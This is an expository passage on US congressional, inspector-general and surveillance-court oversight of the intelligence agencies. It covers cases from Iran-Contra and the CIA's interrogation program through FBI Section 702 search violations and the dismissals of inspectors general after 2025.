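By 1985 both chambers had permanent intelligence committees, and Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from supporting the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, evaded the ban by arming the rebels through a private network they called the Enterprise.

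That summer, newspapers reported that Oliver North, an NSC aide, was helping the contras. Representatives Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and Michael Barnes asked the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, whether this was true. McFarlane assured them in writing that his staff had obeyed the law. In August 1986, North repeated the denial in person to members of Hamilton's committee, and Hamilton accepted it.

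On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the contras and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus, who said he had been working for the CIA. Elliott Abrams, a senior State Department official, then told congressional committees that the government had no part in the flight. On 3 November *Ash-Shiraa*, a Lebanese magazine, revealed that American officials had secretly been dealing with Iran. President Reagan had authorised arms sales to Iran in January and, in the same order, told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Later in November, the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras.

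In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), the political scientist Loch Johnson, who had worked for the Church Committee, concludes from this that overseers should put such officials under oath and check the rumours anyway. The checking probably matters more, because an oath increases the penalty for lying but doesn't help a committee detect the lie. Hamilton had press reports to weigh against the word of senior officials, but no document like the one that had led Snider to the New York office. He could still have looked for evidence outside the government, as Abzug did in 1975. The Enterprise depended on private companies, pilots and donors, and executive privilege would have given them weak grounds for refusing a subpoena.

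Iran-Contra came to light much faster than SHAMROCK. The secret supply network stayed hidden for about two years and the arms sales for a little over one. The permanent committees had little to do with exposing either. They investigated thoroughly in 1987, after the Nicaraguan army had shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine had reported the arms sales.

### Why Congress learns late

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that much of Congress's apparent neglect of oversight, a common complaint, is rational. When members look for violations themselves, which the paper calls "police-patrol" oversight, they waste time on officials who have done nothing wrong, and they miss many violations because they can inspect only a sample of what agencies do. If Congress instead gives people ways to complain and to challenge decisions, those people do the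 searching. Members can then spend their time on violations that voters care about, and take credit for fixing them. Officials who expect complaints may also behave better.

That works poorly when the people affected cannot see the violation, as when their mail is secretly opened. Grossman and Simon add in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008) that few outsiders monitor intelligence. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", without the reporters, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. Insiders can see violations, but they risk their careers and sometimes prosecution by reporting them.

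When somebody raises an alarm, Congress still has to decide whether to believe it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) examines this problem in elections, where challengers have every reason to accuse the incumbent. It concludes that voters learn from such accusations only if they can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. This reasoning applies even more strongly to secret programs, because the accused officials control most of the evidence and can classify it. Hamilton was in roughly this situation in 1985.

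The motives McCubbins and Schwartz attribute to members of Congress make the problem worse. Routine oversight of intelligence agencies happens behind closed doors, so members can seldom tell voters what they achieved. Grossman and Simon point out that members win public attention mainly when they respond to a scandal. A member who wants to be re-elected may therefore still have reason to wait for others to raise an alarm, long after waiting has stopped being sensible for the country.

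*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive branch in general much more often, and in more ways, than earlier researchers had thought. Johnson reports something similar for intelligence after 1975. He estimates that, up to 2003, the committees spent about 28 years on routine oversight and only about three on intense investigations. But these figures measure effort rather than discoveries. All four of the major inquiries he lists began with an outside event: the *Times* story of 1974, the Iran-Contra revelations, the military failure in Somalia together with the unmasking of a Russian spy in the CIA, and the attacks of September 2001.

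Johnson later turned this pattern into what he calls a shock theory. Slick (2018) describes the cycle in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*. A scandal or disaster shocks Congress, which investigates in public and may pass new laws. Its committees then monitor the agencies actively for a while, until their attention drifts to other subjects and the conditions for the next scandal develop. Johnson concludes that sustained press coverage triggers intensive investigations, and that the committees respond reliably to crises but are seldom good at routine oversight.

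The mid-1970s and Iran-Contra fit the theory well. Snowden's disclosures fit it less well, as Johnson acknowledges, because months of front-page coverage led to only modest legislation. The theory also doesn't specify how large a shock must be. Slick, a former CIA officer, could not say whether Russia's interference in the 2016 election would qualify. If researchers can recognise a shock only by the investigation that follows it, the theory can describe past investigations but is little help in predicting new ones.

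SHAMROCK suggests that the theory also understates what Congress can do once a shock has prompted it to investigate. The newspaper story that led to the Church Committee was about the CIA, but it gave the senators a reason to hire staff and demand files, and the staff then found abuses at the NSA.

### Abuses that oversight may have prevented

A defender of the committees can object that officials sometimes drop a doubtful plan because they would have to explain it to a committee, which then gets no credit. Research on government in general partly supports this. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. Grossman and Simon think that even closed hearings deter misconduct, because officials dislike being shamed in front of people who know their work.

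There are signs that the risk of exposure influenced the NSA. In September 1973 Allen asked other agencies to review the names they had put on the watch list, citing growing pressure from Congress, the courts and the press to disclose the NSA's sources. The risk of exposure was also one of the NSA's reasons for ending SHAMROCK. Snider believed that the inquiry did lasting good. In 1999, when he was the CIA's inspector general and had seen a good deal of the NSA's practices, he wrote that the NSA had been "especially scrupulous" about Americans' communications since the inquiry.

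But in most of these examples, officials were reacting to an active threat of exposure rather than to routine inspection. Two decades of resident auditors and annual budget hearings had not deterred the people running SHAMROCK, presumably because none of them expected an auditor to ask about telegrams. Snider's praise for the NSA also came only two years before President Bush authorised warrantless surveillance. The permanent committees were in place then, but only a few of their leaders learned of the program. Deterrence probably prevents some abuses, especially small ones that an agency's lawyers can stop. It seems weakest when a president wants a program and can decide which overseers hear about it.

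### Congressional oversight after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Representative Jim Himes, who will then chair the House Intelligence Committee, told Reuters a week after the vote that he plans to investigate the Trump administration's treatment of the spy agencies. According to the Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, the Republican-run Congress had provided little scrutiny over the previous two years. In that time the administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, cut her office's staff by about 40 per cent, and her actions disrupted the sharing of information with Congress.

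Himes wants to know whether officials dismissed people in retaliation for their findings, and whether analysts now avoid controversial subjects. Outside Congress, *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) also urges the new majority to demand answers.

Much of this would be fire-alarm oversight, since the press has already reported the firings. But part of Himes's evidence comes from routine inspection. He has read a legally required survey of intelligence employees and says it showed that they began to feel real political pressure in 2025. He is also trying to declassify other internal reports on the effects of the firings.

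The Republican-run committee could have pursued the same questions during those two years. Members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own, and Grossman and Simon note that secrecy also makes it hard for them to build public pressure. Whether Congress investigates the intelligence agencies on its own initiative therefore depends heavily on which party controls the committees and whether the president belongs to that party.

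## What inspectors general found

L. Britt Snider spent months in 1975 looking for someone who could tell him about the NSA's surveillance of Americans. An inspector general, by contrast, has cleared staff, an office inside the agency and a legal right to read its files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general used that access to find and publish FBI abuses that no reporter, litigant or committee had documented. His review is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that formal oversight is rarely the first to uncover abuses. The CIA's inspector general had documented worse conduct in 2004, but the public could not read most of his report until 2009.

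### Seventy-seven FBI files

A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records from a telephone company, internet provider, bank or credit agency, issued without a judge's approval. Before October 2001, the FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent, and only a few senior officials at headquarters could sign. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and it let the heads of all 56 field offices sign. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004.

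The law generally forbade companies to tell anyone about a national security letter, so customers did not know that the FBI had their records and could not complain. In November 2005, while Congress was debating whether to renew parts of the Patriot Act, the *Washington Post* drew attention to the growing number of letters. The renewal law, which passed in March 2006, ordered the inspector general to review the FBI's use of the letters, including "any improper or illegal use". The first review, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007), covered 2003 and 2004, as the law required, and 2005, which the office chose to add.

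Glenn Fine, the inspector general, told the House Judiciary Committee on 20 March 2007 how his staff had done the work (Fine, 2007, *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests*). They visited four of the eight field offices that had made the most requests and examined 77 investigative files containing 293 national security letters. Some of the files filled the equivalent of 20 or 30 boxes.

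The inspectors found 22 possible violations of the law or of the attorney general's guidelines in 17 of the 77 files (22 per cent). The FBI had not identified any of them. Some agents had requested full credit reports in counterintelligence cases, which the law did not allow, or had issued a letter after the investigation had lapsed. In other cases, a company had handed over more than the FBI asked for. Breaches of the FBI's internal policies were much more common, affecting 60 per cent of the files, but many were paperwork failures.

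Over the same three years, FBI headquarters and field offices had identified 26 possible violations and reported 19 of them to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, which was supposed to hear about them. A small team reading 77 files found almost as many possible violations as the whole bureau had.

Fine's staff picked the files by judgement, not at random, so the 22 per cent figure may not hold exactly for the rest of the FBI. But Fine saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual, and concluded that a large number of violations had probably gone unreported. McCubbins and Schwartz had objected to police-patrol oversight because inspectors see only a sample of what an agency does. Fine's sample could not uncover most of the violations, but it was enough to show that the FBI's system for reporting its own mistakes was not working.

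It also showed that Congress had been relying on bad figures. Twice a year, the Justice Department sent Congress classified counts of the requests, drawn from an FBI database. When Fine's staff compared the database with the files they had examined, they found 17 per cent more letters and 22 per cent more requests in the files. A committee member could not have discovered this by reading the reports.

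### Letters that promised a subpoena

Fine also found that from 2003 to 2005 a unit at FBI headquarters had sent three telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters," which cited an emergency to request records. He called this one of his most troubling findings. The letters typically stated, falsely, that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. Some did not concern an emergency, and none of the signers had authority to issue a national security letter. In many cases the FBI issued a proper letter months later to "cover" records it already held.

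Fine did not think that agents had deliberately broken the law. He blamed confusion, carelessness, poor training and weak supervision, and pointed out that the FBI could usually have obtained the same records properly. This sloppiness was probably easier to uncover than a deliberate program like COINTELPRO, but it still led the unit to send out a false statement hundreds of times, in a form letter that agents had copied without much thought.

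Some people inside the FBI had noticed the problem earlier. The inspector general's review has a section on efforts by the bureau's national security lawyers to bring the unit's practices into line with the law. The record of the House Judiciary Committee's *Inspector General's Independent Report on the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* includes a *New York Times* article in which a lawyer said an official had warned the FBI two years before. The national security lawyers worked outside the unit, so they may technically have been the first to detect the problem, but Fine's staff seem to have been the first outside the FBI.

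Inspectors general were also the first to tell the public. Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, released an unclassified report on 9 March 2007, the day he sent the review to Congress and about four years after the exigent letters began. The FBI then banned the letters, set up a compliance office and built a new system for tracking its requests. In 2008 his office published a follow-up that examined these measures. Its figures came from letters issued in 2006, before the first report, so they could not show whether the changes had worked. Congress left the looser legal standard in place.

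This case is evidence against all three versions of the claim about formal oversight. The main qualification is that Fine conducted his review because a law required him to, and Congress passed that law during a public argument about a power it already knew existed. Nobody could have ordered a similar review of a program kept secret from Congress.

### What the CIA's inspector general knew

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. Interrogators deprived some of them of sleep and slammed them against walls. They waterboarded three, pouring water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel he was drowning. Justice Department lawyers approved these methods in August 2002. The CIA briefed a few leaders of the congressional intelligence committees that autumn, though those present later disagreed about what they had heard.

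John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, learned about the program from people who worked in it or ran it. The head of the agency's clandestine operations told him that a prisoner, Gul Rahman, had died at a CIA site in Afghanistan in November 2002. In January 2003 the same official reported that staff had threatened another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with a handgun and a power drill. Other employees went to Helgerson's office separately because they feared that what they were seeing violated human rights. He opened a review that January.

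Helgerson's staff interviewed more than a hundred people and examined some 38,000 pages of documents. In May 2003 they went to a CIA site overseas to watch videotapes of interrogations. They counted 83 times that interrogators had poured water on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, and noted that some tapes were blank or broken. The interrogators used much more water than in the method the Justice Department had approved. Helgerson finished his special review in May 2004. He found that the program had produced useful intelligence, but that nobody could easily tell how much of it had depended on the harshest methods.

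The review led George Tenet, the CIA's director, to suspend the methods in June 2004 while lawyers reconsidered them, but officials began to approve them again within weeks. In 2005 the Justice Department wrote new opinions that again found the methods lawful. The CIA showed the review to the leaders of the intelligence committees in 2004, but kept the program secret from most other members until September 2006, when President Bush acknowledged it. In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office.

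Helgerson knew most of the essential facts by the spring of 2004, and had established them without help from journalists. He was in a similar position to the CIA inspector general who criticised the agency's drug experiments in 1963, in a report that stayed secret until the 1970s. Both men could report abuses to their director, but neither could publish his findings or make the director act on them.

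### How the public learned about the prisons

The public learned the story in pieces. In December 2002, shortly before Helgerson began his review, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was using harsh methods at secret sites abroad. On 2 November 2005, the *Post* published Dana Priest's article on the secret prisons. One week later, CIA officers destroyed 92 interrogation tapes.

The *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed the tapes. By then, the notes that Helgerson's staff had made on their visit were among the few independent accounts of what the tapes contained. Early detection had preserved evidence, whether or not it helped stop the program. Anyone who began to investigate after the *Post*'s article would have had little time to see the recordings.

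The report about the tapes also prompted the Senate Intelligence Committee to examine the CIA's written records of the interrogations. Its staff's findings persuaded the committee to begin a full study in March 2009. President Obama had already ended the program in January.

Helgerson's review became public because the ACLU sued under FOIA in 2004 for records on the treatment of prisoners. The government released a version in 2008 with nearly everything blacked out, and a much fuller one on 24 August 2009, more than five years after Helgerson finished the review and more than six after employees first came to him. The day the fuller version came out, the attorney general asked a prosecutor, John Durham, to look into whether interrogators had gone beyond what the lawyers had approved. Durham's inquiries ended in 2012 without charges.

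The Senate committee published a summary of its study in December 2014. Its staff had drawn on more than six million pages of CIA records, and concluded that the agency had held at least 119 prisoners, 26 of them wrongly by the CIA's own standards. Christopher Fox became the inspector general for the whole intelligence community in 2025. His testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), summarised the study's finding that some techniques were ineffective and abusive, and that the CIA had misrepresented them to policymakers and Congress. The CIA and most of the Senate committee's Republicans disputed the study's conclusion that the methods had produced little of value.

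Fox also mentioned allegations that CIA personnel had improperly entered the committee's computer systems during the study. The CIA's own inspector general investigated the allegations in 2014, while the agency was openly quarrelling with its overseers, and found that five employees had done so. His finding led the CIA's director to apologise to the senators.

The study gave the public far more detail than the newspapers had, and it corrected some of what the CIA had told Helgerson about the program's results. But the committee started seven years after the interrogations began. Helgerson was the first to recognise the conduct as probable wrongdoing and investigate it, while the public learned of it through reporters and a lawsuit. No single channel forced the program to close. Publicity, a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on the treatment of prisoners, and the 2008 election probably all mattered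 more than Helgerson's review.

### Why remedies rarely followed

In *Protecting Rights from Within* (2013), the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar compared five reviews by inspectors general at the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security and the CIA to see whether officials inside the executive branch could protect people's rights when courts and Congress were reluctant to. Inspectors general had by then examined the detention of immigrants after September 2001, the handing over of suspects to other countries, military monitoring of protests, national security letters, and interrogation.

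The five reviews varied widely in independence and rigour. Sinnar found that in the strongest, inspectors general made secret practices remarkably transparent, identified violations the courts had missed, and gave other overseers material to work with. Some even challenged conduct that existing law did not clearly forbid. But even these reviews mostly failed to bring remedies for victims, consequences for senior officials or firm new limits on what agencies could do.

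Sinnar attributes this partly to inspectors general needing political leaders to adopt their recommendations. Inspectors general are good at judging whether staff followed the rules and at repairing internal procedures, but they may avoid asking whether the rules are constitutional. The national security letters fit this description closely. The FBI corrected its paperwork and tracking system, but the people whose records it had wrongly obtained generally never found out, so they could not sue.

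Victims who did know fared little better. In 2003 Fine's office published a review of 762 immigrants held after the September 2001 attacks and documented abuse by guards at a federal jail in Brooklyn. Former prisoners relied on the findings when they sued senior officials, but in 2017 the Supreme Court blocked most of their claims for damages.

Sinnar concluded that Congress should modestly strengthen inspectors general, but that they could not replace outside oversight. However, a low rate of remedies is a weaker criticism of inspectors general as a way to detect violations. Someone has to find a violation before a court or committee can remedy it, and an inspector general did that well in both large cases described above.

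### Dismissals since 2025

An inspector general is more likely to look for wrongdoing and report it if the president cannot easily dismiss them. On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". *Undoing Accountability*, a report by Douglas Pasternak for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 21 dismissals in all by early 2026. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one.

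The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the January firings had broken this law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She did not reinstate anyone; Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again, PYMNTS reported. She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of a trade commissioner. The president won that case in June, according to *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026). The inspectors general are making a narrower argument about notice and reasons, but they have little prospect of returning to work.

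Pasternak describes two dismissals that came soon after the officials had criticised their agencies. Trump fired the inspector general for foreign aid one day after he warned that staff cuts had weakened checks on humanitarian spending. The acting inspector general for education lost her post less than two weeks after telling Congress that her department was withholding documents. Neither office dealt with intelligence, but in 2020 Trump had also removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general. The year before, Atkinson had told Congress about a complaint over Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the acting director of national intelligence had held back. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

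The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has 19 per cent fewer staff than at the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). A review like Fine's would be among the harder tasks for a smaller office, because it requires sending teams to several cities to look for violations that nobody has complained about.

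An inspector general produced a useful finding in August 2026 even at the NSA, one of the most secretive agencies. Federal law requires government employees' non-disclosure agreements to state that they may still report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), the NSA could not give investigators a list of the agreements it had written. The investigators searched for themselves and found five. None contained the full required wording, and four did not mention whistleblowers at all.

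The same wording was missing from the template that NSA offices use to admit people electronically to compartmented programs. This omission matters more than the others because the few people inside such a program may be the only ones able to report abuses in it. The missing wording probably has less effect than it seems, because NSA staff take whistleblower training every year and two government-wide secrecy agreements that new employees sign include it. The agency has agreed to correct its own forms. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) noted that the administration was considering a standard agreement for employees across the government, which would make the wording important well beyond the NSA.

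### A complaint that waited for instructions

An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about a serious problem can file an "urgent concern" complaint with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the director of national intelligence must forward it to Congress within seven days. If it doesn't, the employee may still go to the intelligence committees, but only after the director has explained how to do so securely, and the law sets no deadline for that explanation.

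In 2025 that omission delayed a complaint that, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, concerned the director herself, Tulsi Gabbard. In *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence*, a letter to Gabbard's general counsel, the employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026) wrote that their client sent the intelligence community's inspector general a one-page complaint in mid-April and completed it on 21 May. The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime.

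On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee asked to go to the committees, and Johnson's office requested Gabbard's instructions the same day. On 9 June Johnson received new evidence and found the first allegation not credible, but she still could not assess the second. Nobody told the employee about this decision, which did not affect the employee's right to approach Congress. Johnson's office kept asking for the instructions at least once a month.

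Fox took over from Johnson in October. His official biography, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Inspector General*, says he had been a senior adviser to Gabbard. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reported that he blamed the delay on the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general. He also wrote that Gabbard first heard about the request for instructions on 4 December. The lawyers had addressed a letter to her about it on 21 November but sent it through the inspector general's office, so she may not have seen it.

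On 2 February 2026 Fox finally let eight leaders of Congress read a heavily redacted copy of the complaint. He said he would not have called it an urgent concern but had to respect Johnson's decision. According to KRDO, the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that the complaint existed, and Gabbard's office then released Fox's letter about it. Three weeks later Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes protested in a letter that the employee still had no instructions and that officials had withheld the underlying intelligence report by claiming executive privilege (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

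No court or inquiry has found the allegations true, and Johnson thought one of them was not credible, so the case does not count as an abuse. It is still a fair test of the channel. If Gabbard did not know about the request until December, her lawyers' silence was enough to keep a complaint from Congress for six months. She knew by December, but the employee was still waiting in late February. Either way, Gabbard controlled a step that the employee accusing her had to complete.

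In May 2025, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in Johnson's office. Greenblatt, a former head of the inspectors general's council who was among those fired in January 2025, objected in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* (2026). He wrote that people with evident political loyalties do not belong in such an office, though he did not claim to know the facts of the complaint. Gabbard's press secretary said that Johnson's team was the political one. Whoever is right, an employee deciding whether to report a senior official would reasonably want to know who else might read the complaint.

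### Access to the files

Fox has argued that his office is too weak. By law it may see any intelligence record, however secret. But the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) explains that Fox's office has no technical means of opening most records outside the director's own office. It must ask the agencies for those records, and sometimes the person under investigation leads the unit that does the searching.

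In his June testimony, Fox gave an example from January 2026, when he had 14 days to assess a complaint about an intelligence agency. He asked the agency's inspector general whether that office had any related inquiries. The office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review eight days earlier. When the deadline came, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence he needed.

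The complaint channel is also narrow. Fox's office received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five years. Of the seven that arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, it sent none to Congress. It decided that three did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and it rejected two more because the people who filed them had no right to use the process. One of those people had accused a defense contractor of fraud but worked for an employer outside the intelligence community. Referrals may be low only because the complaints were weak, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

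Fox wants Congress to give his office criminal investigators who can compel testimony and preserve evidence. He told the House committee that an inspector general with such powers could have identified the abuses of earlier eras sooner. That is plausible for COINTELPRO or SHAMROCK, which no independent inspector general could have examined at the time. It is less convincing for the CIA's prisons, where Helgerson had the facts within about a year but the program continued for almost five more. Fine did not need the power of arrest to uncover the exigent letters. The law required him to investigate, he could read the files himself, and he was allowed to publish his findings.

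## Violations reported to the surveillance court

Glenn Fine's inspectors read the FBI's files on national security letters because Congress had ordered a review. In programs that the surveillance court supervises, government lawyers check for violations year-round and must report every one they find to a judge. These lawyers have probably documented more individual violations than all the other channels combined, but nearly all were breaches of rules that the court had already approved.

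### From written rules to a published ruling

The process is easiest to follow for Section 702, under which the agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes most of the steps:

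1. **Rules.** Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court written procedures for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the collected messages. A judge approves them or orders changes.
2. **Records.** An FBI employee who searches for an American's name or number needs specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and must write them down. The FBI keeps a log of these searches.
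3. **Audits.** Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the logged searches. A law of April 2024 told them to audit every search that the FBI had labelled as being for an American.
4. **Notices.** The court's Rule 13(b) obliges the government to disclose any violation it discovers. The department also reports violations to Congress.
5. **Rulings.** The judge weighs the violations when deciding whether to approve the next year's procedures, and can demand remedies or further reports.
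6. **Publication.** Officials review the court's significant opinions for release. They now have 180 days to do so, according to The American Prospect (2026).

### The NSA's alert list

Under the court's rules for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, analysts needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before searching for it. But the NSA kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff, and its computers compared the list with new records every day. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 per cent, had met the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order of 2 March 2009.

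The problem emerged almost by chance. Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January where the alert list came up, according to a memorandum to the court by the U.S. government (2009). They sent the agency a follow-up email that day, and the department notified the court within a week. Judge Reggie Walton then demanded to know who in the executive branch had known about the unapproved numbers, and for how long.

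The NSA had followed the standard in part. When a number on the list produced a match, analysts could trace its contacts only if the number had passed the test. Some staff had apparently thought the test applied only to stored records, not to new ones as they arrived. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the practice went back to the first days of the court's supervision, and several officials had sworn to the court that the NSA was following the rules. Judges had therefore repeatedly renewed the program based on false descriptions.

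Walton made the NSA ask the court before searching for any number, except in emergencies, and the restriction lasted until September. The NSA reported further violations in April. The government also began reporting violations in a separate program, which the court had first approved in 2004, that collected records of internet messages. Those reports resulted from a court order to investigate, according to the Clearinghouse's account of that case. The earlier lack of reports probably meant that nobody had looked hard enough for violations.

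### Domestic messages in the 2011 ruling

The NSA collected some Section 702 messages by tapping the cables that carry internet traffic. This method, called upstream collection, produced about nine per cent of the total, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 2 May 2011 the government wrote to the surveillance court to clarify what the method picked up. Quimbee, a legal reference service, explains that the equipment captured whole "transactions", which could bundle several messages together. Some transactions contained only messages between people in the United States.

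The NSA estimated that it might be collecting up to 56,000 wholly domestic messages a year, The Japan Times (2013) reported. On 3 October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that parts of the collection violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He gave the government 30 days to correct the violations, according to the legal site Lawfare. In a footnote quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bates wrote that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about a major program.

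Later that month, the government submitted new rules that restricted access to the material most likely to contain domestic messages. The rules also banned analysts from searching upstream data for Americans, but NSA analysts later broke that ban. In 2017 the court accused the agency of an "institutional 'lack of candor'" for failing to reveal the forbidden searches, according to *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

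Bates went further than Walton by faulting the rules as well as the NSA's failure to follow them. But the court had approved upstream collection before 2011 without understanding what the NSA was collecting. Bates could examine the problem only after the government described it to him.

### FBI searches for Americans

Auditors found few problems with the FBI's searches in the first years after 2008. From about 2016 they found many more improper ones. Many of these were "batch jobs", in which an employee ran a long list of names on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In October 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

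The first remedy was weak. From 2019, FBI employees had to give a reason for each search for an American before reading the results, but they could pick the reason from a menu. According to the inspector general's review, auditors in 2020 and 2021 reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many other searches were accidental, because the FBI's systems included Section 702 messages by default. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* puts the number of improper searches between 2020 and early 2022 at more than 278,000.

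In mid-2021 the FBI changed its search default so that users had to choose to include Section 702 messages. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That autumn it began requiring users to explain their searches in writing instead of choosing from a menu. The 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

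The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The count rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, still 94 per cent below the 2022 figure. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports the same 2025 total, citing an FBI letter to Congress.

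Compliance improved too, though less steadily. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* reports that auditors found 1.8 per cent of searches broke the standard in the round the court summarised in April 2023, and 4.2 per cent a year later. In the latest round the figure was 0.9 per cent, or 171 of 19,364 searches, but one field office accounted for 46 of those violations. A separate check of 4,732 searches that employees had labelled as being for Americans found 31 violations.

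The inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier had apparently stopped. His staff relied on the National Security Division's judgments rather than assessing individual searches themselves, and their review covered only the first year of the new law. Several officials also told them that employees had become too cautious and might miss a real threat. Fewer searches protect privacy, but the FBI may also have skipped some it should have made.

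### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. One FBI system had an "advanced filter function" that listed the people in contact with a surveillance target and let the user select one and read that person's messages. The FBI did not log this as a search. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the National Security Division learned of the tool in August 2024 and told the court in February 2025 that using it counted as searching. The FBI switched the tool off.

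Nobody had recorded a reason for these searches, approved them in advance or audited them. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to judge whether the searches had been proper. The low error rates therefore cover only the searches that the FBI recognised as searches.

In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the court had issued another ruling on 17 March. According to the Brennan Center, which wants Congress to require warrants for these searches, the FBI had been using a similar tool with the Justice Department's apparent approval, and the NSA and CIA had tools like it. The American Prospect reported that the court told the agencies to re-engineer them. A senator said in a floor speech (Congressional Record, 2026) that the press had reported an appeal by the administration. If these accounts are right, the judge rejected a practice that the auditors had accepted,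 so the court can do more than act on the auditors' findings.

### How the NSA caught its own employees

Deliberate misuse is rarer than error, at least in the official figures. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013), in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, listed twelve confirmed cases since January 2003 of people deliberately misusing the agency's surveillance systems. Most had spied on a spouse, a lover or a former partner, but one military analyst had searched a country's telephone numbers to help learn the language.

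| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The employee's own admission or a polygraph test | 5 |
| An audit of search logs | 4 |
| A report from the NSA's compliance office | 1 |
| A partner's suspicion | 1 |
| Not explained | 1 |

Audits could catch misuse within days. One serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and a reviewer noticed four days later. Without an audit, misuse could go unnoticed for years. Another employee admitted in 2011, before a routine polygraph test, that he had looked up his girlfriend's telephone number in 2004. A third listened to women's calls from about 1998 to 2003, until one of the women told a government colleague of her suspicions and the colleague reported him.

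Twelve cases in ten years is a small number for an agency as large as the NSA, but it includes only employees who were caught or confessed. Five of the cases depended on employees reporting themselves, so there were probably others. Seven of the twelve employees resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them.

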